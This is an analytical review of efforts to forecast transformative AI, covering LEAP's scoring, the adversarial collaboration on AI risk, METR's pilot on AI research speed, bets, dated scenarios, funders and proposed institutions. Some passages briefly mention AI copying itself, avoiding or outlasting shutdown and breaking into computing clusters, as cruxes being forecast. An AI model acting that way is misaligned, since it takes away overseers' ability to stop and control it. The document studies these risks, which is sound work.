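The 36% comes from assuming that "rapid" has a 90% chance of winning the vote if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't: 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. The 35% comes from assuming that about 85% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 20% if it isn't. The 35% is the best answer because the institute scores by squared error. If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely result.

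So we can't infer what someone believes about AI from an answer of 23%. A person who is certain that progress won't be rapid would give the same answer if they expected 23% of the panel to say it was. Some respondents probably also misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages with the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted that he had.

Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP and helped develop reciprocal scoring, defended asking about the panel. He argued that even if a stubborn panellist will always say that progress was rapid, it is useful to know what that panellist expects his colleagues to say. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable but replied that one question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. The institute corrected the wording of its report, and both sides agreed that the error didn't undermine the other findings.

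titotal's solution was to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, then add questions about the vote that the institute can score. The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids part of the problem, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The answer still depends on what people think of the panel as well as what they think of AI.

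A good score on such questions would show that someone can predict informed opinion. Panellists could improve their scores by voting for the scenario they had predicted, although a separate jury would prevent this. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less progress than that had no slower scenario to choose.

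### Looking for events that would change minds

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes adversarial collaboration as a way for researchers with rival theories to design studies together that test their competing predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an eight-week attempt in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100.

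| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields | 90% | 88% |
| Median date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

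The gap between the groups shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding didn't explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well. But a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

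The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100, most of which would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

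Resolving a crux narrows the gap between two forecasters on average only if they disagree about how likely it is. In an invented example, a concerned forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. The concerned forecaster thinks a certain discovery is 60% likely, and would move to 24% if it happens and 14% if it doesn't. The sceptic thinks it is 10% likely, and would move to 5.5% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. Their gap of 19 points will shrink to 18.5 if the discovery happens and to 13.5 if it doesn't. If both had given the discovery the same probability, and that probability was right, the expected gap would still be 19 points, because each forecaster's possible revisions would average out. So two people who expect much the same events before 2030 can't expect to settle a disagreement about 2100 by waiting until 2030.

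The two groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both. The forecasts that are easiest to score, such as next year's benchmark results, would therefore do little to settle this dispute.

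### METR's pilot on AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute also worked with METR on a small survey about whether AI could speed up AI research. In the survey, reported in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), eight specialist AI forecasters and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that effective computation (computing and algorithms combined) would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

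The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. Under that condition, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. The gap fell from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose.

This suggests that the groups agree fairly well about what would follow if AI became that good at research. The experts' medians, 20% and 20.5%, are harder to interpret because they may come from different people, and a few answers can change the medians of groups this small. A single person who gave both figures would either be almost sure that AI will pass the test or think that passing it makes little difference.

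The forecasters would have learned much less from a strong result on RE-Bench, METR's test of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected one by 2027. They also disagreed strongly about AI's effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. This gap did not close even when they were asked to suppose that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. Evidence that settled their disagreement about research speed could therefore leave them almost as divided about whether AI will transform society.

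A crux can show that forecasters are consistent, if they say in advance how they would update and later do so, but not that they updated by the right amount. Forecasters can appear open-minded by promising to change their minds if something happens that they are sure won't, or keep their view by arguing that the event didn't count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was unsure whether a crux only required an AI system to restart copies of itself when someone shuts one down, or required it to break into secure computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. METR's definition of progress has a similar weakness, because it relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to compare AI models.

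### Bets and dated scenarios

A public bet gives a forecaster a reason not to exaggerate. In 2002 the futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a version of the Turing test, which requires it to convince human judges that it is a person. Accepting a bet at even odds shows only that someone thinks their chance of winning is above 50%. Bets at other odds can reveal more about a forecaster's estimate. For example, risking $100 to win $400 makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 20%.

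Someone who bets that transformative AI will arrive may have little use for the winnings if it does, so the sceptic can pay first. Suppose the sceptic pays $1,000 today and the believer agrees to repay $3,000 in ten years if transformative AI hasn't arrived. At 5% interest, that $3,000 is worth about $1,842 today. The believer comes out ahead on average if $1,842 multiplied by the chance of having to repay is less than $1,000, which requires more than about a 46% chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years.

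Such a bet is evidence that both people mean what they say, but the evidence is weak if the stake is small compared with what someone gains from being believed. The head of an AI company, for example, could lose $10,000 and consider the publicity worth the money. One result is also little evidence of skill, and someone could make many bets and mention only the ones they won.

A scenario with dates, like *AI 2027*, reveals more of a forecaster's reasoning, since readers can check which steps happened. But a scenario almost never comes true in full. If it contains 20 independent statements that each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 1%, and its author should expect four to be wrong. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, readers can't judge the errors without knowing the probability the author gave each statement.

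A scenario that mostly held up would show that its author understood how one development leads to another, at least over the years it covered. But the author could still choose afterwards which statements to count. *AI 2027* has been accurate about revenue but less accurate about how AI performs in real research, so its overall grade depends on who picks the measures. Before publishing, the author can prevent this by giving each statement a probability and naming an independent grader.

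## Institutions that could support a research community

Someone has to write the questions, appoint the graders, keep the records and pay the forecasters, often for decades. Universities do this in many subjects, but Karnofsky isn't sure that forecasting transformative AI is suited to being an academic field. Academics mostly study how things work, whereas forecasters try to predict what will happen. He compares the forecaster's job to three others, each of which has a related academic field.

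| Job | Its question | Academic neighbour | The neighbour's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election modelling at FiveThirtyEight | Who will win? | Political science | How do governments and constituents interact? |
| Trading in financial markets | Will this price go up or down? | Economics | Why do recessions exist? |
| Charity research at GiveWell | Which charity helps people most per dollar? | Development economics | What causes poverty, and what can reduce it? |

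Election modellers can test a model on past elections, traders soon find out whether they were right, and GiveWell can use randomised trials. People forecasting transformative AI have weaker evidence. GiveWell's work is still the most similar to theirs, because it publishes its reasoning for donors who have to decide now. Karnofsky also notes that climate scientists put a lot of work into forecasting, so universities might be able to host AI forecasting too.

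Neither a news organisation nor a university is a secure home for forecasting research. ABC News closed FiveThirtyEight in March 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied questions like this one for almost two decades, closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with the university's philosophy faculty.

### Acting before a field exists

Karnofsky's forecast was part of an argument that AI could make this the most important century in human history. He imagines a sceptic who finds this too wild and sees a small, insular group telling itself a story about its place in history, with charts to support it. The sceptic wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky agrees that the group is too small, too homogeneous and too insular, but he thinks waiting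 would be a mistake for three reasons.

A research community in AI forecasting may not have time to mature before transformative AI arrives. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, describes two fields that succeeded. The first American centres for bioethics opened around 1970, and 84% of medical schools required a course in the subject or in medical ethics by 1984. Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, started at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and was entering the legal mainstream by the 1980s. If AI forecasting began in 2021, it would mature in about 2036 at the pace of bioethics, or in about 2061 at the pace of law and economics.

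On Karnofsky's figures, the chance that transformative AI arrives before the field matures is a little over 10% in the first case and about 50% in the second. A sceptic won't accept those figures, but even Davidson's lower prior gives 8% by 2036 and 13% by 2060. These are substantial chances that the experts will come too late, and they may be high enough to justify funding research or tests of AI systems, though not necessarily restricting what companies can build.

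Karnofsky also argues that taking the hypothesis seriously is the best way to find out whether it is wrong. He cites Cunningham's law, an internet joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues first took their arguments to AI researchers and economists, but the arguments were too vague to refute. They then wrote the technical reports and commissioned reviews, after which he believed the hypothesis more strongly.

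Publication attracts corrections. Katja Grace found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's study by looking at their published data, and a reader found the mistake in LEAP's first report. But much of the criticism of Cotra's model came from people who already took the subject seriously. Experts who consider the subject silly still have little reason to reply, as Karnofsky admits, so the lack of a devastating rebuttal from them is only weak evidence for his view.

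Karnofsky's last reason is that people who ignore every hypothesis without a consensus behind it will never be among the first to act on a true one. He would rather risk some self-delusion. This shows that the sceptic's rule is too strict, but not how far to relax it. In the 1980s a small group of molecular nanotechnology enthusiasts predicted that tiny machines would build almost anything, atom by atom. Muehlhauser reports that the idea had still attracted little funding or scientific attention some 30 years later. People who acted on every dramatic claim they couldn't refute would have spent a lot of money on it. Karnofsky does ask people to investigate first, and to look especially hard for a bias towards inflating their own importance. How much they should then spend depends on how likely the claim is and what is at stake, which he has to argue separately.

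### The organisations that exist

A handful of organisations already do parts of the work.

| Function | Organisation | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned reports with outside review | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | The reports by Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson |
| Data and measurement | Epoch AI | Records of computing power, an index of AI capabilities, and its own models of AI and the economy |
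| Data and measurement | METR | Time horizons |
| Surveys | AI Impacts | Four rounds of its survey of AI researchers |
| Surveys and tournaments | Forecasting Research Institute | The XPT, LEAP and ForecastBench |
| Tournaments | Metaculus | Public forecasts and contests between people and AI systems |
| Scenarios | AI Futures Project | *AI 2027* and the Automated Coder model |
| Policy research | RAND | The 2026 review of forecasting methods |

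Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A press release reports more than $4 billion in total giving since 2014 and a move from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to advising several large donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

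Research on AI forecasting often takes too long for a field that changes so quickly. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the results of its latest survey. METR's time horizons roughly tripled each year from 2019 to 2025, so AI had changed a great deal by the time anyone could read the answers. Sarma and colleagues think METR, Epoch AI and similar groups have too few resources to keep up with the companies they measure.

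The Forecasting Research Institute uses AI models to produce forecasts faster. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public, regularly updated dashboard on which four AI models forecast disasters. In September 2026, their median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 6%. LEAP's experts had given 2% on a similar question a few months earlier. The institute can ask the models about many more outcomes and dates than it could ask people, but nobody can yet score their forecasts for 2050.

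### Who reviewed the commissioned reports

Open Philanthropy's reports had more outside review than most work on the subject. In 2022 Simon and Vasco looked into the reviewers for *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, part of a "red team" exercise in which participants try to find faults in influential work. They judged the reviewers credible but did not analyse the reviews.

Cotra's model had six named reviewers and an anonymous one. According to the listed affiliations, one of the six worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, one was visiting Anthropic, one worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and one had a grant for AI safety research. Only two were university computer scientists with no such connection listed. Davidson's two reports had 12 reviewers. Four worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or at two similar organisations, and the other eight were academics elsewhere,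 mostly economists and philosophers.

The more influential model therefore had the smaller share of outsiders. People close to a project can still criticize it. Marius Hobbhahn, who had the grant, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident. But reviewers with the same background as the author are less likely to question an assumption they all share. Carlsmith's report had no published reviews, although Simon and Vasco found records of 23 conversations with experts in fields from neuroscience to ophthalmology.

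Simon and Vasco also tried to reconstruct Karnofsky's overall forecast. They fitted curves to the probabilities for 2036 and 2100 from the expert survey, Cotra's model and Davidson's prior. For 2060, the curves gave between 11% and 42%, all below Karnofsky's 50%. They still thought his figure reasonable, because the curves are less reliable between the two fitted years, and because the survey and Cotra's model each gave about 50% directly. But they asked him to say how much weight he had given each source.

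Their own attempt shows how much the choice of weights matters. They gave more weight to sources with narrower distributions, so Cotra's model got 65%, the survey 30% and Davidson's prior 5%. If Cotra's model was overconfident, as Hobbhahn thought, it got too much weight because its distribution was too narrow.

The exercise led to some small improvements. Karnofsky added a note that Muehlhauser's study of past AI forecasts had not been reviewed, and a reader pointed out that Simon and Vasco had swapped two of Cotra's figures in a table. Simon and Vasco also asked whether language barriers had caused Karnofsky to miss research from China, which English-speaking reviewers would have trouble answering.

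### Few funders and shared data

Six of the nine works in Karnofsky's summary of the evidence came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run. Open Philanthropy has also funded Epoch AI, AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and RAND. A funder can shape a field without asking for a particular conclusion, because if it supports the people whose work it finds most convincing, people who disagree with it will have less time to write.

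Funding from AI companies is a more obvious problem. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The arrangement doesn't prove that the score was misleading, but outsiders had to trust OpenAI more than they realized.

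The organisations also depend on one another's data. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index of capabilities. LEAP asks its panel to forecast METR's time horizons, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses Epoch AI's index to choose the models for its dashboard. A mistake in METR's or Epoch AI's data could therefore affect several forecasts that look independent.

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Yet Sarma and colleagues also treat the move towards earlier forecast dates as a strong signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. Their own warning implies that these methods are less independent than they claim, so the agreement deserves less weight than they give it.

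### RAND's proposals

Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and people who study complex systems, who might notice assumptions that current forecasters share. But LEAP's different professions gave similar forecasts, so adding disciplines may not change forecasts much. Paying a historian to find out how long ambitious research programmes have taken, including those that failed, would probably be more useful than adding one to the panel. Davidson had only 11 such cases to work with, all of them successes.

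They also propose that independent teams stress-test the most influential models. The teams would rebuild a model such as Cotra's, vary its inputs, look for cases where its predictions fail, and develop rival models with a different structure. They would also list the leading models' assumptions side by side, so readers could see why their predicted dates differ.

Such a test could have exposed the weakest part of Cotra's model in 2020. A team that varied the inputs would have seen how much the forecast date depended on algorithmic progress. The team couldn't have looked up the right value, but funders would have known which measurement to pay for next.

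Another proposal is that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they forecast. This would make their work more credible but could make it less well informed, because AI companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research. Any one company may hesitate to share its data for fear of competitors and regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on a common way of measuring the speedup and share the results with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

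AI forecasters add a new difficulty, because a company can train its models to talk about AI risk in a certain way, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had affected a forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard, two of the four models were from OpenAI and two were from Anthropic. Their probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

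RAND's review has a similar weakness. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text. Sarma and colleagues found invented citations, misattributed quotations and outdated facts in the drafts, and each of them then checked every reference. They saw no sign that the errors favoured one side. They paid for the work from RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts, and say that donors have no influence on the findings. They thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan for their comments. Consulting the people who built a forecasting model helps a review describe it accurately, but it isn't an independent test of the model.

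Some errors remained after all this checking. The review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about experts and non-experts, ten years after Grace corrected it. One chapter puts AI well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to resist memorisation, while another gives scores of roughly 85% and 70% for two leading models. People make such mistakes without AI too, but anyone using a figure from the review should check it in the original source.

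Sarma and colleagues accept that their proposals can't all be important, because some assume that transformative AI will arrive soon and others that it won't. If it arrives within a few years, most of the new institutions would be too late. They still recommend building the institutions, because creating ones that turn out to be unnecessary would be a much smaller loss than being unprepared.

### Forecasts that nobody uses

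A better forecast is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere complains that AI forecasting has seldom been tied to a specific decision. In the Metaculus tournament on AI progress, for example, forecasters predicted how many papers on language processing would be posted online by 2030, and how much software and information services would contribute to American GDP. He would rather ask whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own grants, though he concedes that such questions may be harder to score.

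Tying a forecast to a decision helps show which further research would be useful. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a centre for testing AI systems, which would prevent $100 million of damage if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and none otherwise. The centre is worth building if the chance of arrival by then is above 10%. Cotra's best guess was 18%, but she thought that anything from 2% to 45% could be defensible. For this decision, finding out whether the right figure is 18% or 45% would be a waste of money, since the government should build the centre either way. Evidence that could push the figure below 10% would be valuable, because it could change the decision.

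Sarma and colleagues likewise think that officials have made little use of forecasts because a bare probability doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. They want more conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment policy. They also suggest agreeing in advance on events that should make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself. But they advise against making the response automatic, because such thresholds are hard to specify well and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them.

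Sempere also blames working conditions. Most forecasting platforms pay badly or not at all, so forecasting remains a hobby, and people drop out as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable. Many forecasters spend little time on each question. Projects tend to end when their leader moves on. He contrasts a survey that Katja Grace runs every few years with one that an institution guarantees to run on schedule, with forecasting questions about its results written five years ahead. The regular survey would be duller to run but much more useful for building a track record.

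### What a larger body could look like

Governments and professions have already built larger institutions for similar problems.

| Model | What it would add | Cost in speed | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Findings that governments have formally accepted | About seven years between assessments | Governments approve the summary line by line |
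| International AI Safety Report | Many expert authors and regular editions | About a year between editions, less with updates | Some authors also build the forecasting models |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members from every region of the world | Annual reports | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Economists' networks, such as the National Bureau of Economic Research | Early circulation of drafts, and a committee that decides when recessions began | Little for drafts, but rulings can take a year | Members mostly share one profession |
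| Government forecasting programmes, such as IARPA's tournament | Money for rival teams and a common scoring rule | Little, but the work can stop when the programme ends | The agency chooses the questions |
| Industry roadmaps, such as the semiconductor industry's | The companies' own data and plans | Little | The companies forecast themselves |

The climate panel's seven-year assessment cycle would be far too slow. If time horizons double every seven months, they would double 12 times between assessments, growing from one hour to about 4,000 hours. Even between yearly reports, they would roughly triple. Experts published the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and had to add updates that October and November because AI was changing too fast for a yearly schedule. Four leading companies then released major models within 25 days.

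A climate-style panel would also have little to assess. Such a panel reviews published research, but most AI forecasting appears on blogs, forums and the websites of small organisations. The panel would leave out Cotra's and Davidson's models if it accepted only journal articles, but if it accepted everything, it would have to do the quality control itself, a job RAND wants independent teams to do.

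The International AI Safety Report would be easier to extend because it already exists. It could include a table of probabilities each year, with scores for the earlier ones. But Tom Davidson co-wrote the 2026 edition, so other people would need to judge his models in a chapter on forecasting. The UN panel has the best chance of including researchers whom English-speaking forecasters don't know, although governments may care more about who is on it than about how well the members forecast.

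A standing committee modeled on the one that dates recessions for economists could decide whether AGI exists, which none of the other institutions would do. LEAP currently leaves that decision to its own panel, and the XPT left it to Nick Bostrom. A committee with published criteria could rule for everyone, including people who had bet on the outcome. It would have to be patient, since the economists' committee announced only in December 2008 that a recession had started a year earlier.

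Government programmes have the best record of improving forecasts, because of IARPA's tournament. A RAND publication proposes similar tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would show who is good at forecasting near-term questions, but not necessarily whose long-range forecasts to trust.

A prominent body could also influence what it forecasts. The semiconductor industry built its roadmaps around Moore's law, which helped companies coordinate their investment, and Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Simon and Vasco mention a risk that official forecasts of imminent AI would make companies and countries race to build it first and spend less on safety. They thought Karnofsky's essay was unlikely to have this effect, partly because his median of 2060 was later than the Metaculus forecast. Companies and governments would find it harder to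 ignore an official panel that expected AI within five years.

### How small fields have grown

These bodies would have little research to support unless more people chose to study the subject. Muehlhauser looked at how other small fields attracted people, so that Open Philanthropy could apply the lessons to research on the risks of AI. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, courses and professorships, often work. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases more quickly.

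Donors and other early funders spent an estimated $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. The new field met little resistance because American doctors had neglected medical ethics. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. Bioethicists were available when courts, commissions and medical schools needed experts.

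AI forecasting could grow as bioethics did, since most machine-learning researchers have given the subject little thought. But bioethicists became the recognised authorities because they were available, without having to show that their judgements were better than doctors'. The first full-time AI forecasters could likewise become the official experts whether or not their forecasts are good. A funder could guard against this by requiring them to publish forecasts that can be scored from the start.

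Law and economics grew mainly by training people who already had influence. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, ran seminars for law professors and judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. Similar training in forecasting might work for AI researchers and officials. It could be modeled on the Good Judgment Project's short tutorial, which has better evidence that it worked than Manne had for his seminars.

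The nanotechnology enthusiasts had less success. They sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of chemists, whose help they needed. Advocates of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, treated specialists in low-temperature biology similarly. According to one cryonics advocate, the specialists responded by changing their society's rules to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser is unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stalled because their central claims were doubtful. But AI forecasters also depend on machine-learning researchers for knowledge and recruits, and a popular scenario such as *AI 2027* reaches the public long before most of those researchers have examined the model behind it.

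An idea can also gain supporters because of who benefits from it. Muehlhauser thinks free-market economics spread so widely after the 1970s partly because its recommendations suited large companies and wealthy donors. Forecasts of imminent transformative AI suit both companies raising money to build it and charities raising money to make it safe. A rapid increase in the number of people making such forecasts is therefore not, by itself, a reason to believe them.

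Small donations from many people funded most of the environmental movement's growth, which made it less dependent on any one funder. AI forecasting probably can't raise money this way, because few people will donate to improve forecasts. The conservative legal movement in the United States is a more realistic example, since a small group of foundations paid for much of it. In a 1980 report to one of these foundations, Michael Horowitz argued that the movement depended too much on business and spent too much effort on short-term activities that were easy to count. The report circulated among the other donors, and many of them moved their money to the kinds of organisation he recommended.
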